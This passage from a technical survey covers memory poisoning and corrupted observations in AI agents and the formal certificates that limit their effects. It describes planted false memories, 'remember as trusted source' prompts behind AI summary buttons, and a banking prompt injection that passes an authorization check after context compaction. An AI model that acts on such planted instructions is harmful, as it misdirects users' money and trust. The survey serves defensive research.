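*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates, for false memories about the user that take effect in a later conversation. When the false memory was already in the context and the new task was related to it, agents across six models took the action the false memory was meant to cause in 60% to 89% of evaluations. On unrelated tasks, the range was 6% to 17%. The paper's introduction calls 60–89% a retrieval rate, but its results give retrieval separately, at 94% to 98% for related tasks and 13% to 18% for unrelated ones.

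From the original document to the final action, success ranged from 3% to 66% on related tasks and from 0% to 5% on unrelated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how one model can look both vulnerable and safe. With a separate program managing its memory, 5.5% of attempts produced a stored memory, the system retrieved 94% of those, and the agent acted on 60%:

0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03

The product of 3% is the better estimate of the risk from this attack, while the 60% is more useful for predicting what happens once a false memory exists, even if it came from a faulty tool instead of an attacker.

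### Cases in deployed systems

Pulipaka and colleagues repeated some of their attacks on public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that real products can store such memories. They can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary attempt would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. The counts also cover only whether the products stored the memory, not how they behaved later.

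Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. The developer of CiteMET, a tool for making such buttons, says that "remember" was never meant to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild could swing enterprise cloud*).

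Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request, or how many later answers changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

The AI-generated summary of Microsoft's report in the OECD entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) misstates the number of companies as "over 50". Microsoft reported 31 companies; the 50 were prompts. A reader with only the summary could not detect the mistake.

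In one case without an attacker, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue through software that replaced the recent history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000. In the game, a guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes he wants tea, an item that does not exist in the original. The model several times treated the tea as required and spent many hours looking for it.

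Google's engineers call the worst cases "context poisoning", in which misinformation about the game spreads through the agent's goals and summaries. Undoing this could take a very long time, during which the model pursued impossible goals. A second instance of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns to catch such errors, but it also caused some of the agent's fixations.

The model's belief about the tea came from its training, not from a false observation. For the second playthrough, the developer told the model to disregard what it already knew about the game, and it avoided several such beliefs. The case shows that false beliefs can survive in an agent's summaries despite plenty of contrary evidence on the screen. It does not show how much the summaries contributed to the belief's persistence, because the model could also have invented the tea again each time.

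None of these cases shows how often deployed agents' memories are corrupted. Measuring that would require sampling stored memories, checking each against the truth, and recording the decisions that used them. Many operators could not begin to do this. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the lowest maturity level as one where agents share memory and write to it without validation, and where contamination between sessions is "indistinguishable from normal operation". Microsoft recommends searching for links that contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source". These searches can find planted requests, but not a false report that an agent saved from a faulty tool.

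## Certificates for attention-based control policies

An operator who can't measure how often an agent's memory is wrong can instead try to prove that the agent stays safe even when some of its observations are false. For a policy that reads its own past, the proof has to cover the whole episode. Several methods supply part of such a proof, but only one of those below covers all three of hostile observations, a policy with memory, and a complete episode.

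### What has to be proved

Let s(t) be the true state at step t, g the sensor, f the policy and F the rule by which the world changes. Then

received observation: y(t) = g(s(t)) + δ(t)

action: a(t) = f( y(t−K+1), ..., y(t), a(t−K+1), ..., a(t−1) )

next state: s(t+1) = F( s(t), a(t), w(t) )

Here δ(t) is the corruption, which is zero when the sensor works, and w(t) stands for chance events such as a slipping wheel. A trajectory certificate for an episode of T steps proves the following statement:

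for every allowed sequence δ(1), ..., δ(T) and every allowed w(1), ..., w(T), the state s(t) is safe at every step

An attacker may choose the corruption δ(t) after seeing everything up to step t. If the randomness is unbounded, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. For example, the robot reaches its goal with probability at least 87% under any allowed corruption.

The strength of the certificate depends on which sequences of errors it covers. Some proofs let every observation be wrong by up to r. Others limit the combined size of the errors over the episode, √(‖δ(1)‖² + ... + ‖δ(T)‖²), to at most ε. One could also allow a few observations to be completely false, which best describes the doorway in the robot's image. A guarantee under one of these limits can be weak under another. An error of size r at each of 1,000 steps has a combined size of about 32r, so a proof for a combined size of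 ε covers constant errors only up to about ε/32.

The input set for each decision must include corrupted observations anywhere in the window. The possible windows depend on the agent's earlier actions, so they can't be specified in advance and the proof has to compute them.

The direct way to prove a policy safe is to track the set of all possible combinations of true state and window contents, computing each set from the previous one. The proof is complete if no set contains an unsafe state. For a robot whose state and sensor reading have four numbers each, whose action has two, and whose window covers 20 steps, each combination has 122 numbers. If the sensor is a camera, the window alone holds many thousands of numbers, and the proof also needs a model of what the camera would show from every position the robot might reach.

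### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, limits that contain every value a network can produce from an allowed set of inputs. The simplest version stores a lower and an upper limit for each number. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which these limits are wider than necessary. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but the simplest version gives −4 to 4 because it treats the two intermediate results as unrelated.

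The excess grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval limits for some of the intermediate layers, the final limits moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. CROWN, a better method, expresses each limit as a linear function of the original inputs, so x₂ cancels out in the example. Both methods are sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify a false claim but can fail to certify a true one. Complete methods split the input set and bound each piece separately, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

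Attention is difficult for these methods because its scores are sums of products between queries and keys. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) extended linear limits to attention. Suppose one number of the query, q, lies between q_low and q_high, and the matching number of the key, k, lies between k_low and k_high. As Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain, the usual upper limit is a plane:

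q·k ≤ k_high·q + q_low·k − q_low·k_high

The plane exceeds the product qk by exactly (q − q_low)(k_high − k). If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the plane gives an upper limit of 3 at q = 1 and k = −1, where the true product is −1. If q or k is known exactly, the limit can be exact.

Allowing corruption throughout the window loosens the limits as well as enlarging the input set. In a per-step certificate, only the newest observation varies. With a causal mask, the keys and values of all older tokens stay fixed in every layer, so their products with the new query add no error. Once older observations can vary too, both factors are uncertain in nearly every product. In a decision transformer with 60 tokens and 64-dimensional heads, each head computes 1,830 scores from about 117,000 products, each of which can add error.

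Liu and colleagues reduce this error with a second plane that fits the other side of the curved surface. In the example above, the lower of the two planes exceeds the true product by at most 1, compared with 4 for one plane. Keeping both planes through every layer would create exponentially many cases. Liu and colleagues therefore express the choice between the planes with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and use existing methods for ReLU to find a single good plane. This gave tighter results on most of 1,400 test problems but was somewhat slower.

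Bounding softmax adds another error. Two items whose scores both lie between −1 and 1 can have weights anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both items have the value 10, the output is always 10, because the weights sum to one. A method that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint and gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes earlier work that adds the constraint. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for softmax itself and tests them on three small attention networks that classify handwritten digits and on a transformer that classifies sentences.

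These models are small, and none of them chooses actions. Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers, including the compact language model TinyBERT, and describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger models. For a single wide layer with a billion weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin's verifier needed 27 GB on one processor, or about half that on each of two. Still, the form of the claim that Liu and colleagues check is useful because any chosen set of words can vary at the same time, each within its own limit, and a window of false observations could be described in the same way.

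Researchers have used bound propagation in reinforcement learning for single decisions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes CARRL, which calculates the lowest value the network could assign to each action, given the possible sensor error, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. This makes each choice cautious, but the guarantee applies to the network's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

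### Closing the loop

Most verification concerns a network on its own, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that proofs are often harder when the network acts in a closed loop. The corridor robot with a window of four readings shows why. At each step, it keeps 90% of its distance from the centre line and steers by −0.5 times the mean reading. Errors of up to r in every reading can push it at most about 1.68r off the line.

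Now suppose a proof stores only the largest possible distance at each step, X(t). Each reading may then be as large as X + r in either direction, so the proof has to allow for steering that pushes the robot outwards:

X(t+1) = 0.9X(t) + 0.5 × (mean of the last four X values + r)

The factors add up to 1.4, so the limit grows at every step. Starting from the centre line, it reaches about 13r after 10 steps and 150r after 20, so the proof fails even though the robot is stable. The calculation treats the readings and the position as unrelated, and so ignores that steering normally pushes the robot back. A proof that writes the readings and the position as linear functions of the same errors would recover the figure of 1.68r. For a transformer, those functions would have to pass through every attention layer at every step, and each pass would add the errors described above.

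*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) simplifies the problem by dividing the possible inputs into a finite number of cells and restricting the controller to one fixed action per cell, so the proof never has to bound a network's activations. The method starts from boxes that contain the possible states and repeatedly calculates boxes that contain all their successors. For a window policy, the cells would have to divide up the whole window, and splitting each of 20 readings into just ten ranges gives 10²⁰ cells.

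The same count limits a certificate for policies with finite memory. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies finite-state controllers, which store their memory as one of a fixed set of states and update it after each observation. For a given controller, it calculates how far the probabilities of different sensor readings can change before the policy is no longer acceptable. This calculation accounts for all the effects of memory, and in principle it covers a policy that acts on a window of discrete readings, since such a policy is a finite-state controller. However, it assumes that the sensor model changes permanently and that no reading becomes possible where it was impossible before. A faulty sensor that confuses two doors more often than expected meets these conditions, but a single fabricated image would not if the real camera could never have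 produced it.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build the network so that its sensitivity is known from the start. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of this work. If a network that scores the possible actions has a Lipschitz constant of L, its choice stays the same for every input change smaller than

radius = (best score − second-best score) / (L√2)

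With scores of 3 and 1 and L = 1, the radius is 1.41. Computing it takes a single run of the network and no separate verification program. If the input is a window of 20 images, the radius applies to all of them together. One image in any position could change by 1.41, or all 20 could change by 0.32 each. A corrupted image can therefore move to older positions in the window without violating the proof's assumptions.

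The usual construction keeps every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, so their product is also 1. This works well for convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, but ordinary attention has no finite constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. LipsFormer, which Luo and colleagues also describe, replaces each part of a transformer with a version whose constant is finite. For instance, it scores items by the angle between vectors, regardless of their lengths. According to Brau and colleagues, such changes have been more useful for stabilizing training than for certification, and no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

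Some certified image classifiers use attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) compares its results with those of one such classifier, CertViT, which scores items by distance and has up to 12 layers. The largest certified networks, however, do not use attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales to billions of parameters but omits attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control", and instead mixes information between positions by shifting it a fixed distance. A policy built this way would lose attention's direct way of finding one relevant frame among thousands.

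A Lipschitz certificate also proves only that a choice is stable. Brau and colleagues note that a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified radius. The constant alone does not solve the closed-loop problem either. The corridor controller has a constant of 0.25, and an argument based only on this figure gives the same factor of 1.4 and the same failure, because the constant limits how strongly the robot steers but not in which direction.

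### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues avoid tracking sets of states. They add random noise to every observation before the policy reads it, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then run many episodes without an attack, 10,000 in their tests, and estimate the probability p of some outcome, such as winning a round of Pong. Against any attacker with a budget of ε for the episode, the probability of that outcome is at least

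Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.95 and ε/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, so the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 0.5) = Φ(1.145), or about 0.87.

The proof compares how likely a given record of an episode, including every noisy observation, is with and without the attack. The policy and the world respond to a noisy observation in the same way whether noise or an attacker produced it, so the probabilities of their responses cancel in the ratio of the two likelihoods, leaving only the probabilities of the noise. Kumar and colleagues then show that an attacker who adapts as the episode unfolds can do no more damage, in the worst case, than one who uses the whole budget, ε, on the first observation. The problem therefore reduces to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are ε apart.

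This argument covers policies that depend on history, because it lets each new state, observation and action depend on the entire record and does not assume the Markov property. The policy may therefore read a window, keep a recurrent state or a rolling cache, and respond to its own earlier outputs. The argument also covers changes in the world. The theorem needs no estimate of how long a false observation persists, because it allows for a false observation that determines everything afterwards.

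The guarantee depends on how the agent stores its observations. In the experiments, the agents read the last four or five frames. The attacker could alter each frame only once, when it arrived, and the agent kept the altered and noisy version for later decisions. The theorem does not cover an attacker who can edit a stored frame, the cache or the agent's notes.

### Noise drawn once or redrawn

A designer might instead store the raw frames and add fresh noise each time the policy reads them, but this weakens the guarantee. The comparison below is derived from the theorem; Kumar and colleagues do not report it.

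Suppose one frame contains an error of size ε and stays in a window of K = 20 steps. If the agent draws the noise once, the attacker has shifted one noisy observation by ε. If the agent redraws the noise at every decision, the same error appears in 20 noisy copies, each with independent noise. Together, the copies are shifted by

√(ε² + ε² + ... + ε²) = ε√K

and the guarantee becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − √K·ε/σ )

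With p = 0.95 and ε/σ = 0.5, this is Φ(1.645 − 2.236), or about 0.28, compared with 0.87 when the noise is drawn once. It would be 0.70 for K = 5 and 0.03 for K = 50.

Redrawing the noise does weaken the guarantee in the worst case, because a policy could average its 20 noisy copies of the frame, which would reduce the noise by a factor of √20 without reducing the attacker's error. Averaging also reduces the noise in accurate frames, so p may be higher with redrawn noise, but it would have to rise from 0.95 to about 0.9996 to restore the guarantee of 0.87. An agent that relies on this certificate should therefore add the noise when an observation arrives and keep the noisy version.

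### What the budget buys

The budget suits faint errors better than false content. Suppose a camera image has brightness values from 0 to 1, and a false doorway changes each pixel in a 20-by-20 patch by 0.5. The size of this change is √(400 × 0.25) = 10. For ε/σ = 0.5, the noise would need a standard deviation of 20, which is 20 times the difference between black and white and would hide everything in the image.

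Useful certificates are also harder to obtain for long episodes. Kumar and colleagues obtained them for one round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but not for a full game, which ends when one player has 21 goals. Their theorem assumes that one error can affect all later rewards, while in Pong each round starts almost afresh. They also show that in one artificial task an attacker can cause exactly the loss their formula predicts, so the formula cannot be improved without some assumption about the task. A useful certificate for long episodes would have to include a proof that the effects of an error fade, either in the environment or in the policy.

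In the shorter tasks, one-round Pong and Cartpole (where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright), the smoothed agents' proven minimum score was higher than the score unprotected agents achieved under attack.

Cartpole also provides rare evidence on how memory length affects vulnerability. A single frame contains everything the agent needs in this task, but an unprotected agent that read five frames was much more vulnerable to attack than one that read only the latest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this was because the attacker could alter 20 input numbers instead of four. Another possible explanation is that each false frame stayed in the input for five decisions. The experiment does not separate the two.

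*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) builds on policy smoothing by training policies for a larger certified radius. It states the guarantee for policies that read only the current observation.

### Bounds that allow for risk

An average reward can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* therefore certifies a different quantity:

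(1/β) × ln( average of e^(β × total reward) ), with β below zero

If an agent earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average reward is 5, but this measure gives 1.4 when β = −0.5. The method bounds how far an attack can shift the probabilities of different episodes, then searches for the worst shift within that bound. It estimates the result from simulated episodes, with 99% confidence.

The guarantee covers hostile observations, but the policy is memoryless. The derivation also assumes that the attacker alters only the initial observation, even though the stated budget covers the whole episode. This gap looks repairable, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies the same limits on the shift in probabilities for an attacker who acts at any step, and for a policy that reads past observations with their original noise. This is an inference from combining the two papers, and neither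 states it.

In a simulated lunar landing, in Cartpole and in a machine maintenance task, training the agent to avoid risk generally raised the certified minimum, particularly for larger attacks. The maintenance task suggests a reason. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so it often makes the same decision even if the reported wear is somewhat wrong. Too much caution lowered the certified minimum again, because the agent repaired the machine too often.

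Some of the tested budgets are too large for a useful guarantee. The lunar lander experiments used noise of σ = 0.05 and budgets of up to ε = 1. At a budget of 0.2, ε/σ is 4, and by the smoothing formula an outcome that has a 99.9% probability without an attack would be guaranteed a probability of only 18%.

### A transformer controller with closed-loop guarantees

The policy closest to this report's subject is a transformer that controls a physical system using a window of its recent states. Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, trained it to imitate the optimal controller for simulated systems such as motors, robot arms and pendulums. These systems are linear, like the corridor robot, so the optimal action and its cost can be calculated exactly. The paper gives three quite different guarantees.

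One guarantee concerns training. It limits how much worse the network imitates the optimal controller than the best network of the same design would, when both are tested on new examples of the controller's own behaviour. Bin Mohaya and colleagues state that this implies nothing about stability, because in use the transformer encounters states produced by its own actions.

Another certificate is a deterministic proof about a region of states. If the error in each action is at most c whenever the whole window lies in the region, and c is small enough, then a system that starts in a certain part of the region stays there. This is the right form for a trajectory certificate because the proof covers the entire window at every step.

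The limit c is very coarse. It comes from adding the largest action the network could produce to the largest action the optimal controller would take, so it would still hold if the window contained false readings of a permitted size, which is more than the paper sets out to prove. But it also holds for almost any policy, including one that does nothing. An inverted pendulum falls over if nobody acts, so if doing nothing is a permitted action, c cannot be small enough for such a system. Bin Mohaya and colleagues did not calculate the constants for any of their systems.

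The main guarantee is a statistical upper limit on the probability that a run's relative extra cost will exceed a threshold. For linear systems, the extra cost is exactly a weighted sum of the squared action errors, so it can be computed for each simulated run. The threshold is the largest relative extra cost in 200 runs. A standard formula then gives the limit from how many of 1,000 new runs, each 500 steps long, exceed that threshold. With none above the threshold, the limit is 0.3% at 95% confidence. This calculation is valid because whole runs are independent draws, whereas the conformal threshold for the maze agents was only a heuristic.

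Across 28 systems, the upper bound on the probability that the extra cost exceeds its threshold was never above 3.1%. The thresholds varied far more. For 20 systems, the extra cost was certified below 10% of the optimal cost. For the inverted pendulum, the threshold was 11 times the optimal cost, so even a run that stays within it can have a total cost 12 times the optimum, and the low probability guarantees little about performance.

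These results do not cover observations corrupted by an attacker. The controller receives the exact state at every step, and Bin Mohaya and colleagues leave noisy and partly observed systems to future work. Random sensor faults would be easy to add, because the statistical argument works for any source of independent runs and the cost formula holds for any sequence of actions. One could simulate faults at a chosen rate and certify the result. However, that certificate would apply only to faults of the simulated kind and frequency, so it would not cover an attacker who looks for a rare pattern that the thousand runs missed.

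### Comparison

Certification methods differ most in how they treat the past. A proof about one decision can cover the whole context window, but it does not cover what the agent will observe next.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | Past observations | Hostile observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation (Liu and colleagues) | Known weights; a limit on each input's change | One decision stays the same | Can cover the whole window, with looser limits | Yes, if small |
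| Lipschitz design (Brau and colleagues) | Known constant; no ordinary attention | One decision stays the same | Covers the whole window if it is the input | Yes, within the radius |
| Reachability with fixed actions per cell | Model of the world; finite number of cells | Contains every state the system can reach | Only if the cells divide up the window | Only if the sets include sensor errors |
| Finite-state analysis | Model of the world and sensor; one lasting change in the sensor | The policy's expected reward stays acceptable | Covers all of the controller's memory | Changed frequencies only |
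| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | Noise drawn once per observation; attacker cannot edit memory | Minimum probability or average reward for an episode | Any dependence on history | Yes, within one budget |
| Risk-sensitive bounds | Noise on each observation; attack on the first one only | Minimum risk-adjusted reward for an episode | None | Yes, within the budget |
| Transformer controller (Bin Mohaya and colleagues) | Linear system; exact readings; independent test runs | Cost below a threshold for 500 steps, with a stated failure rate | Reads a window of recent states | No |

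## What certification would require for language-model agents

Most certificates for control policies assume that a false reading lies close to the true one. Policy smoothing, for example, covers an attacker whose changes have a limited total size. Text has no useful measure of this kind, because changing one digit of an account number can send money to the wrong person, while rewording a whole paragraph may change nothing that matters. An attacker who controls a web page can also replace all of it, so the change need not be small.

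The usual alternative is to count corrupted observations. Of the n observations that the agent reads, at most r are corrupted, and those r can contain anything:

allowed inputs = every set of n observations that differs from the true one in at most r places

One observation here is a whole tool result, email or document, so a false document of 41,000 tokens counts as one corrupted observation. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of limit for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages that a system fetches. The attacker knows the model, the defence and the question, and can write a limited number of the passages. Because the attacker can choose from infinitely many texts, a proof can't check them one at a time and has to bound the effect of a corrupted passage whatever it contains.

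The number of corrupted passages greatly affects how often a model is fooled. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) altered the evidence that a small Llama model used to check facts. The model was fooled in 0.4% of cases with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Testers also have to count how many passages were actually altered, because when Fasolino asked for three, the rule that swapped numbers altered all three only 6% of the time.

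For an agent, a limit of r false observations must also specify the period it covers. A limit for the whole episode will eventually be exceeded if false observations keep arriving, however rarely. A limit for any window can hold indefinitely, but only if nothing from older windows remains.

### What else the proof needs

A system can limit the effects of an untrusted observation only if it records everything derived from that observation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an agent loses that record. The study used Progent, a program that works out which tool calls a user's request justifies and blocks the rest. The version studied does this afresh for each request.

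In one example, a user asks a banking agent about their spending in March. A transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't justify one. When the context later fills up, a model compacts the conversation into a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted such summaries as user messages in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. Progent therefore treats the summary as the user's own words and permits a transfer to the attacker's account.

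Better summaries can't fully solve this. Suppose a document names the account for the rent. Let p_L be the probability that the system permits the payment when the landlord wrote the document, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. If the system sees only text, with no separate record of its author, Fei and colleagues prove that

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who imitates the landlord's documents perfectly makes TV 0. A system that accepts the landlord's account 90% of the time then also accepts the attacker's 90% of the time. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) similarly concludes that, for long-term memory, a fixed filter that judges entries only by their content can't guarantee anything against an attacker who can write any fluent text.

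Fei and colleagues' remedy attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. Compaction keeps these messages word for word, and a check rejects the list if any message is missing, altered or out of order. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent reads only the tagged messages. An attacker can block every action by making the check fail, but can't add a permission.

With a record of origins, the system can also identify what to delete and recompute if an item turns out to be false. Without one, the agent has to discard everything it wrote after reading that item. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that tries to preserve more of the agent's work by estimating which messages influenced a reply and regenerating the reply from those alone. The new reply can't copy anything from the omitted messages,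 but a false message could still have influenced which others the system kept.

Starting a new session is simpler, but Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, requires it to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, including anything outside the visible context. Memory that carries over between sessions violates this requirement, as would a leftover key-value cache.

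The proof must also specify the protected actions, because anything an agent reads will affect some of its behaviour. For the delivery robot, these might be unlocking doors and entering the storeroom, but not the wording of its status reports.

Finally, the proof needs assumptions about the world. Dongol assumes that every tool call passes through a monitor, that a refused call has no effect an attacker can see, and that attackers can't write to trusted sources. The last assumption fails if a trusted calendar accepts invitations from outsiders. A proof for a robot needs further assumptions, such as that the robot can safely stand still when the monitor refuses a movement.

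### Information-flow control

Information-flow control gives each piece of data a label and restricts where data with that label can go. For corrupted observations, the labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". They depend on the data's source, not its content, so an untrusted email may be accurate. Anything computed from several items is labeled untrusted if any of those items is.

The goal is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the protected actions. Let x be the trusted inputs, u and u′ any two sets of untrusted inputs, and P the resulting protected actions:

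P(x, u) = P(x, u′) for every x, u and u′

If the model samples its words, the two sides of the equation are probability distributions. The equation doesn't contain r, so it covers any number of corrupted untrusted items. It also doesn't contain the window length, so a false email can stay in the context for a thousand steps, or return through a summary, without changing a protected action, provided its label follows every copy.

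Attention makes certification difficult because any token in the context can influence every reply. Costa and colleagues' basic agent therefore gives each reply the least trusted label in the conversation so far. Once it reads one untrusted email, its decisions count as untrusted, and it can't take protected actions for the rest of that conversation. If each tool result independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being untrusted, about 8% of conversations are still trusted after 50 results.

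Their full system, FIDES, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Suppose a user wants a summary of their three latest emails sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planning model requests the emails. The system stores their text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The system stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
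3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name, which came from the user, and the name of the summary variable.
4. A policy check confirms that the decision to send and the recipient are both trusted. The system then inserts the summary and sends the message.

If one email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker, only the second model reads it. The email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a recipient or a tool call. An ordinary agent would read the emails itself, so the same check would block its message even if all three emails were harmless.

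Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work in a similar way. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a short program, which an interpreter runs while tracking where each value came from. CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole program before it starts, covering every path it could take. For example, if a policy forbids messages to untrusted recipients, this check rejects a plan that looks up Bob's address in a channel's messages and writes to that address. Because the check allows for loops running any number of times, it also rejects some safe plans.

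This resembles a trajectory certificate because it covers a whole run, but it only proves facts about the order of tool calls and the origin of their inputs, not about the state of the world afterwards.

The proofs behind these systems differ in strength. For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES controls the direct copying of data, so someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and anyone who sees that it didn't change can tell that the balance is high.

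Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a programming language for agents that blocks this leak. They gave a machine-checked proof that every LLMbda program without an explicit override satisfies a form of noninterference. Under the theorem, untrusted text can still stop a run from finishing. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one email and 4% with another, the statistical distance between the two sets of results is at most 3%, the average of the two rates.

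### Security and lost utility

Costa and colleagues tested how much these restrictions reduce task completion by running GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted instructions. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded, after they checked the benchmark's verdicts by hand, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
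|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks alone stopped every attack but made most office, banking and Slack tasks impossible. Hiding untrusted text from the planner made some of these tasks possible again. Some of the remaining failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the stronger model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

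Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. Their own agent, Randori, completed 75% with its checks on. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the difference between 66.7% and 75% could be chance. Randori also allows exceptions, called endorsements, in which its planner declares, before it sees any real data, that a protected action may use a certain untrusted value. This weakens the guarantee, but removing it lowered completion from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus.

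Even without policy checks, CaMeL resisted all but 5 of 622 completed attack runs across two models. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough. On this benchmark, the policy checks stopped only a handful of additional attacks and halved CaMeL's usefulness. The main argument for using them is protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

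### Partition and vote

An agent often has to rely on sources it doesn't trust, but it can compare them when several address the same question. RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A corrupted passage can then affect only its own group's answer. A vote among answers sampled from one shared context lacks this protection, because a corrupted passage in that context can affect every answer.

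Suppose 15 isolated groups of observations vote on whether there is a doorway on the left, and 11 vote no and 4 vote yes. Each corrupted group can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the result stands if

11 − r > 4 + r

which holds for r up to 3. Three switched votes leave 8 against 7, while four turn the result around, 7 against 8. In general, the winner's margin must be greater than 2r. An operator can apply this rule to a live vote. If up to three of the votes in an 11–4 result are already corrupted, the correct votes would still have produced the same winner.

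Xiang and colleagues' main rule requires a margin greater than r because their attacker adds passages instead of altering them. The added passages push the lowest-ranked ones out of the results, and the rule counts votes only among the passages certain to remain. An added passage can therefore give the runner-up a vote but can't take one from the winner. A faulty camera replaces a true observation with a false one, which can do both, so the stricter rule applies to the robot.

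Written answers need another step, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. To certify a question, the certification procedure lists every set of keywords that could remain after an attack and checks the final answer generated from each.

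With Mistral-7B and ten passages, one of them corrupted, RobustRAG had a certified accuracy of 71% on multiple-choice questions about the news, compared with 81% accuracy without an attack. On news questions that required short written answers, its keyword method had a certified accuracy of 38%, compared with 71% without an attack. Under the two kinds of attack that the researchers tried, the keyword method answered 72% of the short-answer questions correctly. Its true worst case is therefore between 38% and 72%, but testing with those attacks alone would have suggested 72%. With five of the ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy fell to zero.

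These figures measure the defence's performance across a set of 100 questions. Unlike the simple vote rule, the keyword certificate can't be used to approve a live answer, because computing it requires uncorrupted passages and the correct answer.

### How persistence uses up the margin

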